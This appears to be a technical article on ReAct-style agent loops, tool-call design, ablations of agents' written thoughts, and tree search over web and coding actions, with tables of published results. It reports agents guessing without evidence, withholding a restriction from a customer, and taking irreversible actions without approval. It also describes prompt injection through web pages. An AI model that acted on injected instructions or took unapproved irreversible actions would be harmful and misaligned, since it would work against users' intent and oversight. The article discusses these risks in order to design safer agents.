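These results support using a loop to collect facts for an article or report, but they also show why each factual sentence should be checked to confirm that it matches an observation in the trajectory and that the observation is about the right subject. The San Marco answer would fail both checks, since no observation mentioned the 2013 film and the page on San Marco was about a district, not a board game.

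Falling back to self-consistency when the search found no answer raised HotpotQA accuracy from 27.4% to 35.1%, but the extra answers come from the model's memory. That is worthwhile in a quiz, but in an article it mixes unsourced claims with sourced ones. The program should therefore either mark the unsourced claims or leave the gap for a person to fill.

Since the loop seems to make reasoning more rigid, it may also help to separate research from writing. The model first runs the loop and lists the facts it finds, each with its source. In a second call, without tools, it writes the text from that list. A person can correct the list between the two calls. Yao and colleagues tested short answers, not articles, so this suggestion is an inference from their failure analysis.

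Live sources can be more current than a model's memory. One HotpotQA question was about the size of a hotel that had grown since the question was written. Of the four prompting methods, only ReAct found the current figure, which would have been scored as wrong because the benchmark's answer was out of date.

### How the loop is built now

In 2022, the program had to pick the action out of ordinary text, and a misplaced bracket could break the run. Current models return a structured tool call, with separate labelled fields for the tool's name and inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives the rule of thumb that if a developer is writing code to extract a decision from the model's prose, that decision should have been a tool call.

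The developer describes each tool with a name, an explanation of when to use it, and a schema that lists the inputs and their types. A weather tool, for example, might need a city and a unit, and the schema can limit the unit to Celsius or Fahrenheit. OpenAI has a strict mode that makes calls reliably fit the schema. A call that fits the schema can still be wrong, such as when it names the wrong city.

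Anthropic describes the loop as follows.

1. The program sends the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The model returns one or more tool calls, with "tool_use" as the reason it stopped.
3. The program runs the tools.
4. The program sends back the whole conversation, including the tool calls and their results.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops for another reason.

The loop has no Finish action, so the model ends a run by replying without calling a tool. It can also stop because it reached a length limit or refused the request, so the program has to check why it stopped before treating the reply as an answer. Some tools, including web search, run in a separate loop on Anthropic's servers. That loop has a maximum number of rounds, and a run that reaches it is returned as paused so the program can resume it.

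The model never runs anything itself, so the developer has firm control over actions. A tool that isn't on the list can't run, whatever the model writes in its thoughts. A tool's description, by contrast, only influences when the model uses it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit with settings for tools, permissions and cost limits. Another kit runs the whole loop automatically, but Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* advises developers to write their own loop if a person has to approve actions. Approval is worth having for anything hard to undo, because the model reads whatever text a tool returns, and a web page can contain instructions that divert it from the user's request. This attack is known as prompt injection.

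OpenAI recommends starting with fewer than 20 tools and never asking the model for information the program already has. For example, if a customer has already selected an order, the refund tool should take the order number from the program.

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the set of tools matters. They turned questions about databases into tasks for ReAct agents limited to ten turns, and built three versions of the tools. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In direct calling, the model had to write all its tool calls without seeing any results.

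| | 7 general tools | About 49 narrower tools | About 125 tools, one of which answers the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average calls needed | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Completed, direct calling | 3% | 9% | 38% |
| Completed, ReAct | 15% | 12% | 50% |
| Stuck repeating a step | 54% | 33% | 1% |
| Ran out of turns | 10% | 30% | 0% |

Seeing the results helped in every version, but the agent got stuck far more often when it had to chain several calls. Combining two steps into one tool is therefore worthwhile where possible, and OpenAI also recommends it for tools that always run in sequence. Having fewer tools helped too, with completion rising from 50% to 71% when Elder and colleagues removed 90% of the tools in the third version. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, so these rates are out of date, but the advice probably still holds.

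### Reasoning between tool calls

In current products, the thoughts come from the model's own reasoning instead of an example in the prompt. Anthropic illustrates this with a request to calculate the total revenue from 150 units at $50 each and compare it with the monthly average. The model calls a calculator, which returns 7,500, and then queries a database, which returns 5,200.

When the model reasons between calls, it writes a thought after each result as well as at the start. In this example, it first notes that it should query the database, then that 7,500 is 44% more than 5,200. The model gives the same answer when it thinks only at the start, so the example shows how the process works but not that it improves accuracy. A thought after a result is most useful when the result changes what the model should do next, as with the two regions called the High Plains.

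According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, developers using earlier Claude 4 models had to turn on thinking between tool calls with a special setting. It is automatic on newer models that determine when to think. Developers can also lose it by accident if they force the model to call a tool. On Claude models that allow this, the response starts with the tool call and skips the thinking, which in the original paper's terms turns ReAct into the actions-only method for that step. Several of the newest Claude models return an error instead.

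The program must also keep the reasoning intact. Anthropic and OpenAI both require it to return the reasoning with the tool result, and Anthropic specifies that the reasoning be complete and unmodified. Google's *Thought signatures* describes an encrypted version of the reasoning that accompanies each tool call. In Google's example, a user wants a taxi two hours before a flight if the flight is delayed. The model checks the flight, learns that it now leaves at noon, and books the taxi for 10 a.m. Each request must include the signatures from all earlier steps, and Gemini 3 models reject a request that lacks one. These rules also limit what a user can edit. In 2022, the thoughts were plain text that anyone could change before the next step.

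### Taking approval away from the model

In an ordinary ReAct loop, the same model proposes an action, approves it and decides when the task is complete. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits these jobs among three separately prompted modules.

- The Brain reads the situation and proposes an action, as in ReAct.
- The Critic checks the action for safety, correct syntax and the explicit requirements of the task, but doesn't judge the strategy. If it rejects the action or is less than 70% confident, the program doesn't run the action and sends the Brain an explanation.
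- The Context Manager rewrites a short summary after every action that runs. The summary may contain only facts that the environment supports, so it leaves out the Brain's unverified reasoning. The run ends only when the Context Manager finds enough evidence in the summary that the task is complete.

Vohra and colleagues tested three models as the Brain on 165 research questions from the GAIA test and 489 software problems from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs.

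| Brain | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, DeReAct | SWE-bench, ReAct | SWE-bench, DeReAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.6% | 65.9% | 65.6% |

The two weaker models improved, although Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance. Opus didn't clearly improve on either test. The Critic and the Context Manager were always Claude models, so part of Qwen3's gain may come from a second model's help rather than from the division of labour.

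A weak supervisor can lower a strong model's success rate. When the smaller Claude Haiku served as Context Manager for Opus, the success rate fell by 3 to 5 points on GAIA. On SWE-bench, it fell by 4.7 points with a one-line instruction for judging completion and by 1.8 points with a better instruction.

For factual writing, the more useful result is how often the runs contained evidence for their answers. Another Claude model read the GAIA trajectories without seeing the reference answers. It found complete evidence for the answer in only 37% of plain ReAct runs with Qwen3, 56% with Sonnet and 61% with Opus. A fifth of Opus's correct runs lacked complete evidence, and Opus admitted to guessing in 21% of all its runs. With DeReAct, Opus's runs with complete evidence rose to 70%, and runs with admitted guessing fell to 15%. Accuracy barely changed, so a test that only counts correct answers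 would have missed this improvement.

All of this raised the average cost of a GAIA question from $1.70 to $4.85 with Opus and from $0.02 to $3.67 with Qwen3. The Qwen3 average is high partly because of failed runs, since at least one in twenty reached the limit of 1,000 steps. The median Qwen3 run cost $0.35, about 35 times as much as with ReAct. A lower step limit would cut the average, but three plain ReAct runs with Qwen3 cost only about $0.06 in total and produced at least one correct answer for 48% of the questions. That is more than a single DeReAct run did, although someone would still have to pick the right answer from the three.

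## Checking whether the written thoughts do the work

When a ReAct agent completes a task, the thoughts in its trajectory may not have caused the success, even though each one looks like the reason for the next action. The model may have needed only one plan at the start, or it may have copied its actions from the solved examples in the prompt. To find out, researchers run ablations, in which they change or remove the thoughts and count how many tasks the agent still completes.

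### Moving and emptying the thoughts

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) ran ablations on ALFWorld, the simulated household, by editing the examples in the original ReAct prompts. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an actions-only prompt, more models and the WebShop test. All three researchers were at Arizona State University.

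A typical thought in the original examples is "Now I find a spraybottle. Next, I need to take it." The researchers made four main changes.

- Thoughts first: they merged all the thoughts into one plan before the first action, with wording such as "Once I find a spraybottle, next I need to take it."
- Generic plan: they also replaced the names in that plan with "the object" and "the desired location".
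- Reordered: they left each thought in its place but reversed the order of its sentences.
- Empty phrase: they replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

The models copied the pattern of their examples, so these edits also changed what the models wrote during the game. The table shows the percentage of games completed. The GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and the others played 60.

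| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts first | Generic plan | Reordered | Empty phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 41.0 | 28.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 42.5 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | – | 23.3 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 |

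All four OpenAI models did better when the thoughts came first than when they came between the actions. Three of the four did at least as well with the empty phrase as with real thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance.

Claude Opus doesn't fit that conclusion, because the content of the thoughts mattered for this model. Its success rate fell from 56.6% to 50% with the thoughts first, and to 30% with the empty phrase. The first drop is four games and could be due to chance. The second is 16 games, and a gap that large would occur about 0.3% of the time if the two prompts were equally good.

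The published confidence intervals, about ±10 points, are also too narrow for Opus and GPT-4. That width fits a sample of 100 games, but these two models were tested on 60, which gives about ±13 points.

Both GPT-3.5 models did better with a plan at the start than with actions only, as did Opus, though less clearly. The study is therefore better evidence against writing thoughts between actions than against writing them at all. The June version of GPT-4 is the exception, and the study's strongest evidence that thoughts can do harm. It completed 70% of games without thoughts, 40% with a plan first and 26.7% with ReAct.

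The researchers also tried examples containing two failed commands, each followed by the simulator's reply, "Nothing happens". This raised the OpenAI models' scores in most cases, to as much as 60%, and the researchers took this as evidence that weak guidance works as well as ReAct's. But the prompt printed in the journal version's appendix is an actions-only prompt with two mistakes added. It contains no thoughts, so it can't show which kind of thought works best.

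### Changing the examples

ALFWorld has six types of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere. The original prompts always contained two examples of the same type as the task being solved. Verma and colleagues changed the examples in several ways, including replacing 36 names with synonyms, showing only the shortest route to the goal, and taking one or both examples from another type of task.

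| Model | Original examples | Synonyms | Shortest route | One from another task | Both from another task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 | 20.1 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 50.7 | 47.6 | 39.5 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 16.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 43.3 | 60.0 | 6.6 |

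When both examples came from another task, every model failed more than 93% of its games. The researchers argue that the models were imitating the closest example instead of reasoning about the task.

The synonym result is weaker than it looks, because the replacement program also changed letters inside other words. It turned "open" into "oballpointpen" and "potato" into "saucepanato". The example therefore taught the model to type "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", which the simulator wouldn't recognize. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may be due more to this error than to any difficulty with synonyms, although GPT-3.5-Instruct and Opus coped with the same prompt.

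The swapped tasks have a similar problem. For a heating task, the model saw two examples of putting an object somewhere, and for a cleaning task, two examples of cooling. Going by the published list of swaps, the examples for five of the six task types left out a command the task required. The prompts for the GPT models didn't list the commands either, and a model can't deduce the exact wording a simulator accepts. The missing commands would also explain why one matching example was enough for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Opus.

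However, missing commands can't explain everything. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to move one object and the task was to move two. It fell from 18% to 0% when the examples were about heating food and the task was only to put an object somewhere. In both cases, the examples should have contained every command the model needed, so the model generalized poorly.

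### The WebShop results

In the simulated shop, none of the six models succeeded on more than 9% of requests with any version of the prompt, compared with 40% for ReAct in the original study. Bhambri and colleagues couldn't obtain the original requests and drew their own at random. They suggest that the new requests resembled the example in the prompt less than the original ones did, but they didn't measure this.

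| Model | Requests | No thoughts | ReAct | Thoughts first | Empty phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 500 | 7.24 | 7.16 | 7.52 | 7.40 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 4.64 | 2.24 | 4.68 | 4.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500 | 1.44 | 3.16 | 3.28 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 50 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The 9% comes from a second set of GPT-4o results in the journal version's appendix. These results are nearly twice as high as those in the table but rank the prompts in the same order. GPT-4's 8% and 4% represent four purchases and two purchases. ReAct did worse than prompting without thoughts on GPT-4o but better on Llama. Because nearly every run failed, these comparisons show little about what thoughts contribute, but they do show that the original prompt transferred badly to new requests and models.

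### How this fits with the original comparison

Similarity between the examples and the task can explain why both versions worked as well as they did, but not why ReAct did better, because Yao and colleagues used the same examples with and without thoughts. ReAct also did better with all six pairs of prompts, with relative gains of 33% to 90%.

Testing whether the thoughts matter less when the examples closely match the task requires four prompts: matching examples with and without thoughts, and mismatched examples with and without thoughts. The Arizona State study has no actions-only prompt with mismatched examples. It did test mismatched examples with the thoughts first, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell from 46.6% to 10.4%, so moving the thoughts didn't remove the dependence on examples.

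The two studies also used different models, and some of the newer ones had trouble with the prompt's format. In the Arizona State tests, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B failed every ALFWorld game with every prompt. GPT-4o added explanations that the simulator couldn't read as commands. Claude models also failed every game until the researchers told them to give one action at a time without extra text, but the same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to about 1%. Some differences between prompts may therefore reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

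Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025), in *ReflAct*, got very different results from the same two models on 134 ALFWorld games. They compared ReAct with acting without thoughts, planning once at the start, and their own method, ReflAct. In ReflAct, each thought describes the agent's situation in relation to the goal, such as "I am at cabinet 2 and have found a spraybottle", instead of only choosing the next step.

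| Model | No thoughts | Plan at the start | ReAct | ReflAct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 30.6% | 29.1% | 60.5% |

These results support half of the Arizona State argument. In ALFWorld, a plan at the start worked at least as well as thoughts between actions. But all four models did better with thoughts than without them, and the content of the thoughts made a large difference to the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its success rate ranged from 20.9% to 39.6%, depending on which combination of its situation, the goal and the next step it wrote out.

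The position of the thoughts matters more in other settings. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 27.5% of the time with ReAct, 14.7% with a plan at the start and 14.2% with no thoughts. A plan written before the first action can't reflect what the agent later discovers.

Kim and colleagues also tested how a thought affects the next action by pausing Llama-3.1-8B in the middle of a task to heat an apple and varying the thought. Without a thought, heating was the most likely action, but other actions also had some probability. A relevant thought made the right action more likely, while thoughts with false information made wrong actions more likely.

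Across the 134 games, the uncertainty of the next action, measured as entropy H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a, averaged 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with ReAct. If the logarithms are natural, this is like choosing among 1.35 equally likely actions instead of about 3.4. Thoughts therefore made the model's choice of action less uncertain, but not always correct. Even GPT-4o failed some games with ReAct that it completed without thoughts.

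So an agent can succeed without thoughts and still follow a misleading one if given one. Removing a thought tests whether the agent needs it, while replacing it with a different thought tests whether the agent acts on it.

### What newer ablations add

The Arizona State study is strong evidence that a prompt built on examples can fail when the task changes, and that the written thoughts aren't necessarily why such a prompt succeeds. It can't settle whether the same is true of models trained to reason between tool calls without solved examples to copy.

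Training studies suggest that this reasoning helps a model learn to use tools. *PRIOR* (2026) reports an experiment that removed intermediate reasoning steps from the demonstrations used to teach a model to call tools. The model was less accurate after later reinforcement learning, even when the total amount of reasoning before calls was similar. The experiment doesn't show that the finished model needs every thought it writes.

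Several studies have removed or added a "think" tool, which lets an agent write a note to itself without doing anything else. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) tests one in an agent that solves puzzles by working out how one coloured grid turns into another. One part of the system looked for patterns and another wrote a program to apply them. Removing the think tool from the second part lowered the share of puzzles solved within two attempts from 57.5% to 51.75%. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, ran with its built-in reasoning off, so the tool may add less when that reasoning is on.

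Tests in customer service gave the opposite result in most cases. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) made agents use a think tool before every step of simulated conversations. The table shows the average success rate without and with the tool.

| Model | Shop | Airline | Phone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 64.1 → 59.7 | 43.3 → 35.3 | 39.3 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 → 65.5 | 44.0 → 52.0 | 46.7 → 45.2 |
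| GPT-5 | 74.8 → 69.6 | 50.7 → 42.0 | 24.9 → 28.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 71.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 49.3 | 41.5 → 41.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.8 → 66.7 | 45.3 → 40.7 | 38.1 → 37.1 |

Forced thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 comparisons. Li and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the agent not passing on information. In one conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. Without the think tool, the agent explained that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. With the tool, the agent wrote a private note about the request but never mentioned the restriction, so the customer agreed to the cancellation. A prompt telling agents to share such information made the drop in success rate smaller.

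The length of the reasoning also affects accuracy, at least for small models. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests and had it choose one of two to four functions and fill in the inputs. Accuracy was 44% with no reasoning, 64% with up to 32 tokens and 25% with up to 256. Without reasoning, the model picked the wrong function in 30.5% of cases. Up to 32 tokens of reasoning cut that to 1.5%, mainly because the model named the right function before writing the call. With up to 256 tokens, its reasoning strayed from the task and it sometimes called functions that didn't exist. A 7-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. However, both models always used all the tokens they were allowed, which a current model might not do. The test also covered only tasks that needed a single call.

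Larger models seem less sensitive. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini was given reports of bugs that didn't exist. It correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more.

Good results don't guarantee sound explanations either. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 30 agents had to design drones, test them and explain what made them survive. Some designs did well, but the agents had often found these by trial and error, and only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. More reasoning brought no consistent benefit.

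Thoughts may also matter most right after the model writes them. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past thinking from an agent's history cut the input by about 63% without lowering the agent's average score on 80 tasks. The agent could still think before its next action.

### An ablation to run on an agent

A developer can test four versions of an agent on about 100 tasks whose success a program can check. The model, tools, tool instructions and step limit should be the same in every version.

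- Full thoughts: the agent writes a thought before every action.
- Thoughts first: it writes one plan before the first action and then only acts.
- Empty thoughts: the program inserts the same uninformative sentence before every action.
- None: the agent only acts. If the prompt has solved examples, the developer deletes their thoughts and keeps the actions, as *Verify--Backtrack Loop* (2026) does for its comparison.

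Built-in reasoning should be turned off, or the model may do the same hidden thinking in every version. Some models don't allow this. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) could only compare high and low reasoning for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still produced about 198 reasoning tokens per step at the low setting. When reasoning can't be turned off, the test measures only what the visible thoughts add to it.

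The developer should also read some of the outputs, because a model may still reason in its reply when thinking is turned off. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that with thinking disabled, 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers to open-ended questions contained visible reasoning. If such reasoning appears before the tool calls in the "none" version, that version still contains written thoughts.

The developer should run each version several times on every task. They can count a task as completed if most of a version's runs succeed, then compare two versions by the tasks that only one of them completed, as in the test for trees.

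| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Full beats thoughts first, empty and none | The agent benefits from thoughts that respond to new observations |
| Full and thoughts first tie, and both beat empty and none | A plan helps, but the agent doesn't need to keep rewriting it |
| Full and empty tie, and both beat none | The extra text or the format helps, not the content of the thoughts |
| All four tie | The agent doesn't need written thoughts for these tasks |
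| None beats full | The thoughts are distracting the agent or replacing useful actions |

The trajectories behind the last result may show how the thoughts do harm. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that did a calculation in their thoughts instead of running code, steered a search towards an answer they already expected, or assumed a document was unavailable without trying to access it.

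If the prompt contains solved examples, the developer should also run the "full" and "none" versions with examples from another kind of task, and keep a complete list of commands in the prompt. If both versions get much worse, the agent depends on examples of the same kind of task whether or not it writes thoughts. If only the version without thoughts gets worse, the thoughts help the agent adapt to unfamiliar tasks.

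## Branching over actions

A ReAct agent follows a single path, so it never observes the results of alternative actions. A tree of thoughts compares alternatives, but its evaluator scores untested steps. Some systems combine the two in a tree whose nodes each hold a thought, an action and the resulting observation. The evaluator scores a node after the observation arrives, so real feedback can correct a mistaken prediction about the action.

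Suppose an agent has to buy a waterproof jacket for under $100. An evaluator given only the words "open the sale page" might rate that step highly. If the page lists only shoes, an evaluator given the page's contents can lower the rating, and the program can go back and try the search box.

### One pass through the tree

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) combines ReAct with Monte Carlo tree search. The resulting system, LATS, keeps searching until an attempt succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

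1. Select: starting at the root, the program moves to the child with the highest selection score, and continues down until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expand: the model proposes several actions there, usually five. The program carries out each one and stores the observation.
3. Evaluate: the model rates each new node. The program combines this rating with a score that favours actions the model proposed more than once.
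4. Simulate: the program continues from the best new node, expanding and evaluating at each level, until the attempt ends. The environment then returns a reward r.
5. Pass the value back: every node on the path adds 1 to its visit count N and averages the reward into its value, so V becomes (V × (N − 1) + r) / N.

After a failed attempt, the model also writes a note about what went wrong and reads it in later attempts.

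The selection score of a node s with parent p is UCT(s) = V(s) + w × √(ln N(p) / N(s)). The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches with few visits. The weight w sets the balance between them and was 1 in most of the experiments.

Visit counts start at 1, so the evaluator's first rating counts as one visit and real rewards gradually outweigh it.

Suppose the jacket agent has made seven attempts from the shop's home page, five through branch A and two through branch B. Branch C has only the evaluator's rating. The home page's count is therefore 8.

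| Branch | Visits | Value | Selection score | Score after C fails | Score after B earns 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: use the search box | 6 | 0.60 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| B: browse by category | 3 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| C: open the sale page | 1 | 0.20 | 1.64 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

C has the lowest value but the highest selection score, so the eighth attempt goes through it. That attempt scores 0, and C's value falls to (0.20 × 1 + 0) / 2 = 0.10. The ninth goes through B and finds a jacket that meets 90% of the requirements, which raises B's value to (0.50 × 3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.60. A and B now have equal values, but B has fewer visits, so the tenth attempt goes through B again. With w = 0, the program would have used A instead of C for the eighth attempt. In a test on HotpotQA, lowering w from 1 to 0.5 cut accuracy from 63% to 55%, while raising it to 2 made no difference.

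### What the first systems achieved

The table shows the results for GPT-3.5. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and Reflexion is a loop in which the model writes notes on its failures and then retries.

| Method | HotpotQA, 100 questions | HumanEval | WebShop, 50 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct | 32% | 56.9% | 28% |
| ReAct, best of 50 or 30 attempts | 38% | – | 32% |
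| Reflexion | 51% | 68.1% | 35% |
| LATS | 63% | 83.8% | 38% |

The HotpotQA figures are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the agent received feedback from the environment on whether each answer was right. In the shop, LATS beat the best of 30 ReAct attempts by only three purchases. On HumanEval, each action was a complete program and the reward was the share of model-written tests it passed, so the search was closer to guided retrying than to choosing small steps. GPT-4 had less room to improve there, scoring 80.1% alone, 91.0% with Reflexion and 92.7% with LATS.

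Much of the benefit came from the model's ratings. Without them, LATS scored 37% on HotpotQA, about the same as repeating ReAct 50 times. A successful search on that test used about 173,000 tokens on average. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS multiplied the computation for HumanEval by 80.

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) moved to more realistic websites. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, and VisualWebArena adds 910 tasks that depend on images. Instead of Monte Carlo tree search, the team used best-first search, which always continues from the most promising unexplored page. GPT-4o scored each page by judging the screenshots so far 20 times. Each verdict counted as 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 for failure, and the program averaged them.

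Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, but it used up to 20 times as many model calls. On a subset of 200 visual tasks, a small search completed 32%, while choosing the best of several complete attempts stopped improving at 30%. A larger search completed 37%, and one with a perfect evaluator completed 43.5%.

### Later systems on web and coding tasks

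Several later systems address the weaknesses of searching over individual clicks. *Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) branches over short plans such as "filter results by price" and leaves the clicks to a separate module. *WebUncertainty* (2026) explores more when several actions look plausible. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) discards impossible actions, merges duplicates and postpones risky ones. The table compares these systems on WebArena with AgentOccam and ScribeAgent, two agents that don't use tree search. AgentOccam trims what the model has to read, and ScribeAgent was trained on records of people's work on websites.

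| System | Model | Tree search | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Koh and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | 19.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | 39.2% |
| AgentOccam | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 43.1% |
| *WebUncertainty* | GPT-4-Turbo | Yes | 46.9% |
| ScribeAgent | GPT-4o | No | 53.0% |
| Dihan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Yes | 54.6% |

The best agent that uses a tree scores only 1.6 points higher than the best agent without one. All these models are now old, so the table is a better guide to the methods than to what current agents can do.

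An ablation on 155 of the tasks shows where WebOperator's gains came from. A plain ReAct agent completed 47.7%. Listing only the actions possible on the current page and rejecting invalid ones raised this to 53.5%, while still generating one action per step. Generating several varied candidate actions raised it to 54.8%, but adding a simple tree search lowered it to 51.6%. The full system, with better rules for choosing actions and returning to earlier pages, reached 60.0%. It completed ten more tasks than the improved single-action agent but generated 3.6 times as many actions.

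*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) identifies the immediate, objective feedback from compilers and tests as a key advantage for search in software engineering. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the model direct such a search in two roles. In one role, the model reads a short summary of every saved state, picks one to resume and writes an instruction. In the other, it carries out the instruction and sees only the path to that state. The program restores the saved copy of the code but doesn't score states or follow a fixed search order.

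With a 9-billion-parameter model trained for the task, TreeFlex solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified. FoldAgent, which handles subtasks in temporary branches and keeps only a report of each, solved 43.3%. An average run took 29.3 minutes with TreeFlex and 6.4 minutes with FoldAgent. Before training, TreeFlex solved 51.1% and FoldAgent 31.7%, but a better prompt raised FoldAgent to 49.5%. Most of the gap before training was therefore due to FoldAgent's prompt rather than TreeFlex's tree.

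Training also cut the share of TreeFlex's runs that returned to an earlier state from 43% to 12%, while its success rate rose. Some of the benefit may therefore come from keeping each context short and free of abandoned work.

### Actions that a search can't undo

A program that tries several actions from one state has to return to that state after each one. Zhou and colleagues point out that this is easy in many language tasks, because the program can give the model the earlier text again. But doing so doesn't undo what the agent did on a website. In the simulated shop, an attempt ends when the agent clicks "Buy", so LATS could buy up to 30 products while looking for the right one, and on a real site the customer would have to pay for all of them.

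Scrolling and opening a menu change only the page on the screen. Sending a message, placing an order or deleting a record changes data on a server or in someone else's inbox, and the browser's back button doesn't undo those changes.

**Resetting a sandbox.** The safest place to search is a copy of the environment that a program can restore. Someone has to build and maintain the copy, and the chosen actions must then work in the real system. Code is well suited to this, but a restore can still be incomplete. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) explain that saving a running software container doesn't reliably preserve shared memory or the links between background processes. Restoring the code files, as TreeFlex does, is simpler but may not restore running programs.

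**Replaying actions.** Koh and colleagues reset the website and repeated every action that led to the chosen page, because the back button can lose typed text and the scroll position. This takes longer when more actions led to the page, and a coding agent may have to repeat slow compilations and tests. The result can also differ from the first time. If the actions include placing an order, replaying them on a live site could place it twice.

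Dihan and colleagues reduce both problems. Their program jumps to the nearest page that has its own address and looks the same after a refresh, then repeats only the remaining steps. It does this in a second browser tab and stops the return if a page no longer matches its stored copy. On a site that changes constantly, every return may fail, which leaves the agent with a single path.

*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) has the language model predict the next observation and reward for an action without taking the action. Looking three steps ahead with four actions per state can require 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predictions before each real action. The predictions can also be wrong. In the bound that motivated the design, an error of δ per step can reduce the agent's expected reward in proportion to δ / (1 − γ)², where γ is the weight of each step's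 reward relative to the one before. At γ = 0.9, this expression equals 100δ.

To make the predictions more accurate, the agent records facts after each attempt, such as the location of a hole in a grid. It may have to fall into the hole to discover it, so this method suits games and sandboxes better than a first purchase with real money.

A program can pause before an irreversible step and ask the user to approve it. This takes the user's time, and the program has to recognize such steps in advance. WebOperator's quick check flags presses of the Enter key and clicks on most buttons, except those with labels such as "back" and "search". After the action runs, a second check tests whether the browser tried to change data on the server. Only about 37% of the flagged actions turned out to be irreversible. If a program used the first check to decide when to ask for approval, most of its requests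 would be unnecessary, and people might start approving them without reading.

WebOperator tries safe actions first. Once it has carried out an irreversible one, it discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. This keeps the search consistent but doesn't protect a user from a wrong order, because WebOperator doesn't ask for approval before an irreversible action. For real accounts, it makes sense to let the agent search freely while it reads, compares and drafts, and to require approval before it sends a message or makes a payment.

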